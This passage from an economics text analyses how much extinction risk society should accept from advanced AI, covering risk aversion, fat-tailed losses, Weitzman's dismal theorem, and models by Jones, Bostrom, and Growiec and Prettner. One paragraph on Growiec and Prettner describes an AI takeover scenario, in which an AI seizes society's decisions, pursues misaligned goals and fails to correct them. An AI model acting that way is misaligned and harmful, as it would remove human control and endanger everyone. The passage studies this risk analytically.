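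People's willingness to pay for their own safety supports the same side. If the value of other goods fell quickly as people grew richer, the rich would pay far more than the poor to reduce their risk of death. Chetty cites work by Louis Kaplow, who used estimates of how much more the rich pay to put an upper limit on γ.

Those who favour higher values reply that a decision about risk should be based on how people behave when they face risk. Investors forgo large returns to avoid losses in bad times, and many people refuse a gamble that could double their income for life. On this view, working hours measure only one source of caution, and a society deciding about a dangerous technology should consider all of them.

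Growiec and Prettner also report an evolutionary argument for a higher γ. If each member of a group separately faces a 10% risk of death, most survive and can have children, but if they all share a single 10% risk, there is a 10% chance that the whole group dies. Natural selection should therefore favour more aversion to shared risks than to individual ones, so estimates of γ from personal gambles would be too low for a technology that affects everyone at once.

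They also expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may tolerate far more risk than the average person. They treat results with γ at or below 1 as partly accounting for this. Using a lower γ may help predict what will happen, but these leaders' risk tolerance is no reason to lower γ when calculating what the society itself would pay.

Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1. They test 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and describe 2 as high, though it would count as low in much of finance.

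### From small gambles to tenfold ones

Many households that consume $50,000 a year would refuse an even chance of gaining $550 a year or losing $500. Under CRRA utility, this refusal implies a γ of at least 9. But a household with γ = 9 would also refuse an even chance of unlimited wealth or a 9% loss of consumption, which few people would turn down. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the problem is general. As Chetty summarises the result, an expected-utility model that produces realistic caution about moderate stakes also produces unrealistic caution about large ones.

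People must therefore have other reasons for refusing small gambles. They may dislike any loss relative to what they have now. They may also have commitments such as rent, so even a small cut in income falls entirely on the rest of their budget. These commitments matter less after a large permanent loss, because a household can move somewhere cheaper. So values of γ estimated from small gambles are likely to be too high for a gamble whose effects last for generations.

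Very large losses can create the opposite error, because people need a minimum of food and shelter. Suppose that utility is −1/(c − 0.05), where the minimum is 5% of present consumption, or $2,500 for this household. Relative risk aversion is then 2.1 at present consumption, which no existing method could distinguish from 2, and 4 at a tenth of present consumption. For the tenfold gamble, this small change raises the break-even cost from 8% to 47%. The same minimum makes much less difference with logarithmic utility, where κ* moves from −531% to −491% and the household still wants the technology.

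A constant γ is also questionable for gains. A tenfold rise in consumption brings 90% of the greatest possible gain in utility at γ = 2, but only 45% at 1.26, the estimate from the happiness surveys. Those surveys compare people whose incomes differ greatly, so they provide some evidence about large gains. But none of the methods uses data on a whole society that permanently loses nine tenths of its consumption, and when γ is above 1 the result depends mainly on that kind of outcome.

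### A range to use

A range of 1 to 4 for γ fits this evidence best. The lower end matches the corrected mean in economics and the labour-supply estimates after Chetty's adjustment, and is just below the estimates from happiness surveys. A person at the upper end would narrowly refuse an even chance of doubling their income or losing 20% of it, as most of Barsky and colleagues' respondents did. The range also includes the values Pindyck and Wang use to explain share prices. Some of the corrected finance estimates are higher, up to 7, but they come from asset prices, and leaving out disasters can inflate such estimates. Some labour-supply studies support values below 1, but few of the other methods do.

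Within this range, the evidence is too weak to justify a single value. A study of a technology gamble should report κ* at γ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the switching point, and should report ψ separately if the technology arrives later or changes growth. It shouldn't average the four results. For the tenfold gamble settled today, the household would pay for a block at γ = 2, 3 and 4, but the −531% at γ = 1 pulls the average down to −94%. If the possible loss is far larger than any in the data, the study should repeat the calculation with a minimum level of consumption.

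The switching point then shows whether the choice of γ affects the decision. If it lies above 4, a household with any γ in the range would refuse to block the technology even for free. If it lies inside the range, as it does for the tenfold gamble, the study has to report that the decision depends on γ.

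## Losses with no clear lower limit

In the tenfold gamble, the worst possible loss is 90%, which limits κ*. Nobody can set such a limit for a technology that doesn't exist yet. An analyst who thinks a 90% loss is possible usually has to allow a smaller chance of losing 99%, and a still smaller chance of losing 99.9%. When γ is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the answer depends on whether these probabilities shrink faster than the utility losses grow.

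### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as either tail of the normal distribution (the bell curve), probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail, such as that of the Pareto distribution, they fall only as a power of the outcome's size, or more slowly.

A Pareto curve and a normal curve can look alike over the range where data exist. The economist Martin Weitzman fitted both to estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). Both curves give a 50% chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the Pareto curve gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, which is 20,000 times the normal curve's 0.00007%.

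The dangerous tail of a technology gamble is near zero consumption. Suppose that if the technology brings a loss, the chance that X, consumption as a fraction of its present level, falls below x is x^a, for any x between 0 and 1. With a = 2, consumption falls below half its present level in 25% of losses, below a tenth in 1%, and below a hundredth in 0.01%. Each time consumption halves, there is a one-in-four chance that it will halve again. A smaller a means a fatter tail.

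### When the expected harm becomes infinite

With γ = 4, utility is −1/(3c³), so each halving of consumption makes it eight times as negative. With a = 2, each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, so it adds twice as much to the expected harm, and the total has no limit. If γ is 2 and a is unchanged, each halving makes utility only twice as negative, so it adds half as much as the one before, and the total is finite.

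The general condition takes three steps.

1. Given a loss, the probability density of X is a·x^(a−1).
2. The average of X^(1−γ) over all losses is therefore the integral of a·x^(a−γ) from 0 to 1.
3. If γ is below 1 + a, the integral equals a/(1 + a − γ). If γ is 1 + a or more, it is infinite.

An infinite average makes the certainty equivalent in the break-even formula zero, so the household would give up any share of its consumption short of the whole to block the technology. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a loss with this tail makes the average infinite, so neither the probability of a loss nor the size of the gains affects the result.

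### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An analyst could avoid this problem by assuming a thin tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this assumption is hard to defend because uncertainty about the odds themselves fattens the tail. He called the result the dismal theorem.

1. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, measured relative to today's. It equals μ + sZ, where μ is its expected value, Z is a random shock of standard size, and s is the scale of the uncertainty.
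2. If analysts know s and Z follows a bell curve, very low values of Y are rare enough that the expected marginal value of future consumption, which is proportional to E[e^(−γY)], is finite.
3. In practice they have to infer s from a limited number of observations. However many they have, they can't rule out that s is much larger than it appears.
4. Averaging the bell curves over every value of s that remains possible gives a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails.
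5. As Y falls, the marginal value of consumption grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of Y. The growth in value eventually wins, and the expectation is infinite.

Step 4 has a large effect even on outcomes short of the extreme tail. By direct calculation, a bell curve with a known scale puts the chance of an outcome six standard deviations below the mean at about one in a billion. If analysts estimate the scale from ten observations, the chance is about one in 15,000. With more observations, the fat part of the tail starts further out but does not disappear. The general theorem also covers shocks with a fixed worst value, because the unknown scale can still make the resulting outcome arbitrarily bad.

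If the expected marginal value is infinite, the household would give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, since that unit might come when the household has almost nothing else. This holds for any γ above zero. But the household would pay almost everything to avoid the risk only if γ is above 1, because with γ below 1 even losing everything reduces utility by a finite amount.

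With a tail of the form x^a, the expected harm is finite if a is large enough. But the tail in Weitzman's theorem is fat in the logarithm of consumption, so for any γ above 1 the expected harm remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

He argued that cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risks such as climate change can depend mostly on assumptions about outcomes that nobody has observed, and that analysts who ignore the tail have to justify doing so. He did not conclude that society should spend all its income on preventing climate change. He thought it was clear that policy should be more cautious, but not how much more. He also wanted more research on extreme outcomes and on emergency measures for dealing with them.

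Weitzman thought the theorem was more relevant to some dangers than to others. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the risk from large asteroids very low. Natural selection has already acted on countless genetic mutations, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants. Weitzman included runaway computer systems among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but he considered climate change more worrying, partly because of what he called raw intuition.

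### The objections

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem depends on two strong assumptions, that utility falls without limit and that the tail is sufficiently fat. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) illustrates the first with an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If an impact would reduce consumption to zero, a society with γ above 1 would pay to deflect the asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate small risks of this kind when removing them is ruinously expensive.

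To test the second assumption, he measured the tail of past economic collapses, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods. He estimated a at 4.2 for all falls of at least about 15%, but at only 2.4 for the most extreme ones. Taking a as 3, he reasoned that γ would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, likewise says the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

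This evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. A γ of 4 is at the top of the range that studies of risk aversion support, and if a is 2.4, the threshold falls to 3.4. The lowest part of the tail in his data also comes from a single country, Liberia. A collapsing country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which would not be possible if a technology ruined every country at once.

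Nordhaus also proposed limits on the uncertain quantities. Ice cores covering 400,000 years suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, and such a firm limit removes the infinity. Weitzman had already granted that physics might limit the warming, but argued that this would not limit the harm, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

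Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include a policy. An infinite expected loss matters to a decision only if the decision changes it. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice between measures. The break-even formula for blocking a technology assumes that the present path has finite utility. If that path has its own fat tail, for example from nuclear war, expected utility is infinitely negative whether or not society blocks the technology, and the formula can't compare the two choices.

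In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Pindyck rejects the idea that the marginal value of consumption becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero. If marginal value has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because a fat tail takes some of its probability from moderately bad outcomes. In Weitzman's own curves, for example, if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 29% with the thin tail and 25% with the fat one. The chance of at least 10°C is far higher with the fat tail, but if warming beyond 5°C did no further harm, the thin-tailed case would be worse.

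In his 2011 reply, Weitzman called infinity "a side show". He agreed that analysts can easily remove it by changing the utility function, cutting off the distribution or putting a finite value on death. But the large finite number that replaces it depends on where they set the limit, and they have little evidence for choosing one limit over another.

Evidence on how often the problem arises in practice is mixed. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol looked for fat tails in estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. They found support for the theorem in only one of the three economic models they examined, and only when discount rates were low.

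### How much the floor matters

The usual fix is to set a floor below which consumption can't fall. An invented example shows how much the answer depends on that floor. A technology multiplies consumption by 10 with probability 99.9% and brings a loss with probability 0.1%. Losses follow the x^a distribution with a = 2, cut off at the floor and rescaled so that the remaining probabilities add up to 100%. The household has γ = 4, so without a floor it would give up almost everything to block the technology.

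With a floor at f, the average of X^(−3) over losses is 2/(f(1+f)), and the break-even condition becomes

(1−κ*)^(−3) = 0.999 × 10^(−3) + 0.001 × 2/(f(1+f)).

The table gives the results of this calculation.

| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Floor for a household consuming $50,000 | Break-even cost κ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 a year | −71% |
| 0.1% | $50 a year | 21% |
| 0.01% | $5 a year | 63% |
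| 0.001% | $0.50 a year | 83% |

The household would refuse to block the technology even for free if its consumption could not fall below 1% of the present level, but would give up a fifth of its consumption forever if that floor were 0.1%. Lowering the floor adds only outcomes between 0.1% and 1% of present consumption, which together have a probability of about one in ten million. The household switches from refusing to paying at a floor of about 0.2%, or $100 a year, and no economic data could show whether the true limit is above or below that.

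κ* also depends on how the analyst imposes the floor. At the 0.1% floor, it is 21% if the analyst drops deeper collapses from the distribution and 31% if the analyst instead treats them as stopping at the floor.

Changing the utility function leads to the same difficulty. Suppose the household's utility is −1/(3(c + s)³), where s is a small constant. Utility then has a lower limit, so no floor on consumption is needed. In the same example, κ* is −115% if s is 1% of present consumption, about zero if it is 0.1%, and 54% if it is 0.01%. Relative risk aversion at present consumption is between 3.96 and 4 in all three cases, so we couldn't distinguish them by observing how people behave today.

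Weitzman based his floor on how much people pay for safety. He assumed that dying is as bad as living at the floor, and he valued a life in years of consumption. With γ = 2, valuing a life at 100 years gives a floor of 1%, and valuing it at 1,000 years gives 0.1%. He used higher values because he was considering the loss of a civilisation. Society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended life if the value is 1,000 years, and 33% if it is 100 years.

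With γ = 4, his method gives much higher floors of 15% if a life is worth 100 years of consumption and 7% if it is worth 1,000 years. The household in the example would then not pay for a block. A floor of 0.1% would require a life to be worth over 300 million years of consumption, which counts against the lowest floors in the table. But the 15% floor is also hard to believe, because it implies that life on less than about $7,500 a year is no better than death, and much of the world's population lives on less. Constant relative risk aversion at γ = 4 therefore seems to describe poorly how people value consumption that far below present levels.

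An analyst who is unsure of the floor has to average the harm under each possible floor, not the break-even costs. If floors of 1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the two break-even costs average about −4%, but the household would pay 54%, because the lower floor accounts for nearly all of the average harm. Weitzman similarly argued that when experts disagree, a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one.

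Weitzman warned that computer simulations may miss the outcomes that matter because they sample at random. If the floor in the example is 0.1%, about nine in ten simulations with a million draws would contain no outcome below 1% of present consumption, and would lead to the wrong conclusion that the household should refuse a block. Calculating the tail directly or oversampling it avoids this error.

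Nordhaus's test for whether tails dominate a decision is to include rarer and rarer events and see whether the answer settles. In this example, with no floor, it settles at −881% when γ = 2. When γ = 3, the expected harm grows without limit as the floor is lowered, but so slowly that the household would start paying only if consumption could fall to about 1 part in 10^215 of its present level. So the divergence condition alone doesn't show that the tail matters in practice. The analyst also has to calculate κ* at several floors that are plausible for a real society.

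### Gains with no clear upper limit

When γ is below 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the problem comes from extreme gains instead of extreme losses. Suppose that if the technology succeeds, the chance that X exceeds x is x^(−b), for any x above 1. The average of X^(1−γ) over successes is then finite only if γ is above 1 − b. If γ is 1 − b or lower, the average is infinite, so the household would accept the technology however bad failure was, and no finite payment would persuade it to agree to a block.

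A household with γ = 0.5 faces a technology that destroys all consumption with probability 90%. With probability 10% it brings a gain with b = 0.25, so one gain in ten exceeds 10,000-fold. The analyst then sets an upper limit on the gain and rescales the distribution as before. If the limit is 100-fold, the household would give up 90% of its consumption to block the technology. If the limit is 10,000-fold, it is indifferent, and if the limit is a millionfold, it would agree to a block only if its consumption rose tenfold in exchange. An advocate of the technology could reverse the decision by raising the limit, which nobody can check.

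Logarithmic utility avoids both problems for tails of these forms, because the average of log X is finite for any positive a or b. When γ is above 1, unlimited gains are not a problem, so for γ between 1 and 4 only the lower tail can make the answer infinite.

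## Counting human extinction

If extinction is modeled as an economic loss that reduces consumption to zero, its utility is minus infinity when γ is 1 or more, so even the smallest chance of extinction would justify giving up almost everything to avoid it. Nobody treats their own death this way. People drive to work, and some take dangerous jobs for higher pay, so they must regard death as a finite loss.

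CRRA utility ranks the consumption levels of a living household but doesn't measure how bad death is. Economists have to add that separately, and they have some evidence for it because people often pay to reduce their risk of dying.

### A finite value for death

The standard repair adds a constant, ū, to the utility of being alive and sets the utility of death at zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

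Assigning death a utility of zero is only a convention, but the constant ū matters because it sets the difference in utility between living and dying. The household always survived the gambles in earlier chapters, so a constant would have appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out.

To choose ū, economists use the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

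Here u(c) is the utility of a year alive. Dividing it by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That is roughly the value of life used in the United States for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With present consumption set at 1, ū must then be 6 at γ = 1, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

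When γ is below 1, utility is zero at zero consumption even without the added constant, so an analyst could treat death as zero consumption. But a year of life would then be worth 1/(1−γ) years of consumption, which is only 2 at γ = 0.5 and doesn't reach 6 until γ = 0.83, so matching the evidence usually still requires the constant.

The break-even formula for a gamble settled today needs one extra term. Let δ be the probability of extinction and M the average of X^(1−γ) if people survive. Ignoring normal growth for now, and with γ above 1:

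1. Accepting the technology gives expected utility of (1−δ)·(ū − M/(γ−1)) a year.
2. Blocking it gives ū − (1−κ)^(1−γ)/(γ−1).
3. Setting the two equal and replacing ū with v + 1/(γ−1) gives

(1−κ*)^(1−γ) = (1−δ)·M + δ·(1 + (γ−1)·v).

In the formula, extinction is therefore equivalent to a permanent fall in consumption to a particular level. The table gives that level for v = 6, calculated directly.

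| γ | Consumption level as bad as extinction | For a household consuming $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | $124 a year |
| 2 | 14.3% | $7,100 a year |
| 3 | 27.7% | $13,900 a year |
| 4 | 37.5% | $18,700 a year |

The repair has the same weakness as Weitzman's floor, because at γ = 4 it implies that anyone living on less than $18,700 a year would be better off dead. At γ = 2, it also ranks the bad outcome of the tenfold gamble, a 90% fall in consumption, as worse than extinction. The function works tolerably for a choice between prosperity and death but is unreliable for comparing death with extreme poverty.

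### How long to run a dangerous technology

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this repair to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept from advanced AI. His analysis first circulated as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and later appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run the technology. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume a constant amount forever.

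One more year of use gives each person extra consumption worth g·c·u′(c) in utility. It also puts their whole utility, u(c), at risk with probability δ. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times normal American growth, and δ at 1%. g/δ is then 10, so society should keep using the technology until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 at the start. How much consumption must rise first depends on γ. Under logarithmic utility, v is 6 + log c, so consumption has to multiply by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society would stop after four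 and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it would stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already 6, so society shouldn't start at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes both risk figures as made up, and nobody can measure the true risk. Yet doubling the figure from 1% to 2% cuts the time that a society with logarithmic utility should run the technology from 40 years to zero. The rule is therefore more useful for testing a proposed risk estimate than for deciding how long to run the technology. With v at 6 and growth at 10%, the first year is worth the risk only if the chance of extinction in that year is below 1.7%.

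### A single risk at the start

Jones's second model is closer to the question of blocking. Society decides once whether to adopt the technology. Adoption kills everyone immediately with probability δ, and otherwise growth rises permanently. With present consumption set at 1, expected lifetime welfare per person is

U = ū/r − 1/((γ−1)·(r + (γ−1)g)),

where r is the rate of impatience, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones sets r at 2%, half of it from a death rate of 1% a year. Growth is 2% without the technology.

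At γ = 2, U is 325 on the present path and 341.7 with 10% growth. Growing five times as fast therefore raises welfare by only about 5%, so society should refuse the technology if the risk of extinction exceeds 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would raise U only to its ceiling of 350. The table shows Jones's cutoffs, including those for a technology that also halves the death rate.

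| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or lower, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1.

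A cutoff gives the point at which society would want to block the technology if blocking were free. The same welfare equation also gives the largest share of consumption, κ, that society would permanently give up to stay on the 2% path. Jones doesn't report these figures, so the next table shows them, calculated from his equation, for the case of 10% growth with no change in mortality.

| Extinction probability δ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
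|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4,791% | −113% | −23% | 0.2% |
| 5% | −3,050% | 1.6% | 33% | 37% |
| 10% | −1,717% | 41% | 51% | 50% |
| 20% | −505% | 67% | 65% | 60% |

At γ = 2, society would give up almost none of its consumption to block a technology with a 5% chance of killing everyone, but two fifths of it for ever if the chance were 10%. The figure climbs quickly because lives are worth so much more than small amounts of consumption. One percentage point of extinction risk lowers welfare by 3.4 units, while giving up the first 1% of consumption lowers it by only 0.25 units. Just above the cutoff, society would therefore give up nearly 14% of consumption to avoid each extra point of risk. This is more than the 6% that a value of life of 6 would suggest, because society expects to get richer on its present path and, at γ = 2, the value of life rises roughly in step with consumption. The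 climb slows later because each further sacrifice hurts more. Once the household has given up half its consumption, losing another dollar reduces its utility four times as much as losing the first did.

The earlier rule that κ* rises with γ does not hold on the right-hand side of the table. At a 20% risk, κ* falls from 67% to 60% as γ goes from 2 to 4. The evidence on v fixes how bad death is at present consumption, so a higher γ doesn't make extinction any worse. It does make a large cut in consumption worse, so the household will give up less consumption to avoid the risk.

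For serious risks, then, the answer depends more on v than on the choice of γ between 2 and 4. At γ = 2 and a 10% risk, κ* is 9% if a year of life is worth 3 years of consumption and 66% if it is worth 12. American figures may also be wrong for a danger that threatens everybody. Jones points out that poorer people would accept a greater risk of death in exchange for extra consumption, because it benefits them more. With the same utility function at γ = 2, a society with a quarter of American consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to 21%, compared with 4.9% for the United States.

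### Longer lives

The strongest argument against a block is that the technology might save lives as well as endanger them. Jones considers a technology that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model. The acceptable risk of extinction then rises to between 25% and 30% at γ = 2 or 3, because each extra year brings the full utility of being alive, whereas extra consumption adds little once utility is near its ceiling. Jones says that deaths avoided and deaths risked are measured in the same units.

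Wealth contributes very little to this result. If the technology halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 25.8%, compared with 29.0% when growth also rises to 10%.

Compensating people for forgoing such a technology also becomes difficult. At γ = 2, if the risk of extinction is below about 24%, no increase in consumption would compensate society for a block, because even infinite consumption on the present path gives less welfare than the gamble. At a risk of 25%, society would agree to a block if consumption nearly quadrupled, and at 30% it would give up 15% of its consumption to block the technology.

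The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more extreme version of the case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. They could expect about 1,400 years if medicine developed by such an AI held everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Developing the AI immediately would therefore lengthen the average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

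That number is so large mostly because a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one next year. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the cutoff to about 44%, calculated directly from Bostrom's two life expectancies. If medicine added only 20 years, the cutoff without discounting would be 33%. These are still large risks, so the argument holds under more modest assumptions. But it depends on the technology delivering longer lives and on people having no safer way to get them.

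Bostrom calls this stance "person-affecting", meaning it considers only the interests of people who already exist. According to a note in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deciding which timeline is best overall would require weighing other important factors too. Living people's interests may also include more than their own survival. In a discussion of the paper on the website LessWrong, one reader objected that ordinary people also care about their children and about the world not ending. Someone replied, defending the stance as one component of a more complex moral view.

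### People not yet born

Extinction also prevents the birth of everyone who would have lived later, and for many people this is the main reason to fear it. A calculation that counts only the living omits this loss. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another forum essay, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, while actors who value only their own survival should accept larger risks.

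Jones's model includes later generations through r. Someone who cares more about the distant future uses a lower rate of impatience, which lowers r. For infinite consumption with no change in mortality, the acceptable risk is

1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g/r),

where g is growth without the technology. At γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2, or the 7.1% in the table. As r approaches zero, the second fraction does too. If future generations count fully, no chance of extinction is worth taking for the sake of wealth, because growth would have made them rich anyway.

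The conclusion reverses if the technology lowers the death rate. Jones reduces the rate of impatience minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. For a technology that brings infinite consumption, at γ = 2, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the technology halves the death rate. In the second case r is only 0.05%, so the future after a successful launch is worth over eleven times the future without the technology.

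This result depends on how many people are born. Only the difference between births and deaths affects r, so if families had fewer children as lives lengthened and the population grew no faster than before, r wouldn't change and the cutoff would return to 3.1%. The 91% comes from a population that grows half a percentage point faster for ever, making it about 150 times larger after a thousand years than it would otherwise be. Jones offers a second example to show that the birth rate isn't decisive. In it, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and a society that doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of 50%. But the population still doubles, and the added people account for the gain.

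The figures do apply to people alive today without any assumption about births. A living person who discounts the future at 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying also has an r of 2%, and would gain from a lower death rate just as Jones's original table shows. The mortality argument is therefore strong as an appeal to the interests of the living, but it extends to later generations only for those who think a larger population is good in itself.

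A technology could also help later generations by protecting humanity from other dangers. If the chance of extinction from all other causes is 0.1% a year and the technology would cut it to 0.01%, humanity's expected future lengthens from 1,000 years to 10,000. Someone who values all those years equally would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 90%. Growiec and Prettner doubt that there is so much to gain. They argue that natural dangers alone would leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. They think AI without safety guarantees could shorten it to decades and might also make the other dangers worse.

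### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

Growiec and Prettner reach far stricter conclusions than Jones. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and set out four uncertainties: whether it arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions in society, whether its goals then conflict with human welfare, and, if they don't at first, whether the AI will correct its own goals when problems emerge later. People can no longer intervene after a takeover, so humanity dies out, or permanently loses control of its future, if the AI's goals are wrong from the start, or if they go wrong later and the AI doesn't correct them. With even odds at each step, the probability of such a catastrophe is 19%. They don't offer an estimate of their own, because published guesses range from about zero to nearly 100%.

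The ways things could go wrong differ in timing. An AI with no regard for people might kill everyone at once by using the energy and materials they need. One that values most human needs but omits an essential one, such as oxygen, would become lethal only once it could stop supplying oxygen. Such an AI might also pursue a harmful goal that its designers included by mistake. Other dangers build up as a side effect of rapid growth, or appear when an AI that everyone depends on stops working.

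Their main case uses γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. Growth is 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and 30% with one, on the assumption that slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Society should then develop the technology only if

- the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%; or
- extinction is certain but at least 196 years away.

Society should never develop the technology if the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. With a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, society should develop AI only if there is less than about a 1.2% chance that an AI whose goals are right at first later fails to correct them and kills everyone after 50 years.

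The 0.28% is much lower than Jones's cutoffs, even though γ is below 2 and growth is three times as fast. Most of the gap comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and death has a utility of zero. This is Jones's repaired function, except that the value of life is set by the choice of minimum instead of by evidence about v. Their published cutoffs fit a present C of about 47,000, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar a year.

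The table shows what this implies at their discount rate and growth rates. The values of life and the last column are recalculated from their equations.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published cutoff for immediate extinction | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

At γ = 1.5 a year of life would be worth about $20 million, compared with the $250,000 that Americans' own choices suggest. Using the lower figure raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 16%. Growiec and Prettner cite leaders of AI companies whose guesses of the risk range from 10% to 25%. All of these guesses would rule out the technology at a cutoff of 0.28%, but only some would at 16%. Growiec and Prettner's finding that a cautious society should avoid AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends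 on a value of life far above the usual estimates, or on some separate reason to treat extinction as worse than the deaths it involves.

They also state that a more patient society would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. This holds for their results with logarithmic utility, where the cutoff rises from 45% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. But at γ = 2, the same fall in the discount rate lowers their cutoff from 0.0012% to 0.0002%, which agrees with Jones's result for a society that gains only wealth.

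Growiec and Prettner's estimates of willingness to pay are high for a different reason. They report them only for γ = 1, on the grounds that a more risk-averse society would either not build the technology or pay almost everything to remove the danger. At γ = 1, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. Even a 1% chance of immediate extinction, combined with a 1% chance of delayed extinction after 50 years, would justify 25%. But the payment buys a safe AI that still delivers growth of 30% a year. It doesn't buy a block. The same logarithmic household would refuse to block the technology for free at a 10% risk, because its cutoff is 45%. Its 87.5% is therefore not a break-even cost, and belongs with the question that Jones (2025) asks in *How much should we spend to reduce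 A.I.'s existential risk?*

Lowering the value of life to 6 also reduces this figure only from 87.5% to 80%, a much smaller change than in the cutoffs. Under logarithmic utility, much of what the household would lose through extinction is the explosive growth itself.

### One chance in ten that everyone dies

All these calculations treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, an assumption Jones acknowledges in his conclusion. With eight billion people, expected deaths are 800 million in both cases, and each person faces the same 10% chance of dying. Jones notes that many people don't regard the two as equally bad, and that adopting their view could lower the cutoffs.

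One difference is that survivors can have children, a fact the evolutionary argument for a higher γ also relies on. A somewhat higher birth rate would restore the population within a few generations, and knowledge and institutions would mostly survive. Jones's model leaves out this recovery because its birth rate is fixed, so a population that loses a tenth of its members is permanently a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish individual mortality from the risk of extinction and find that reproduction can partly or fully offset the first but not the second. They also find that people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. This may help explain why societies spend little on such dangers, but it doesn't make extinction less bad.

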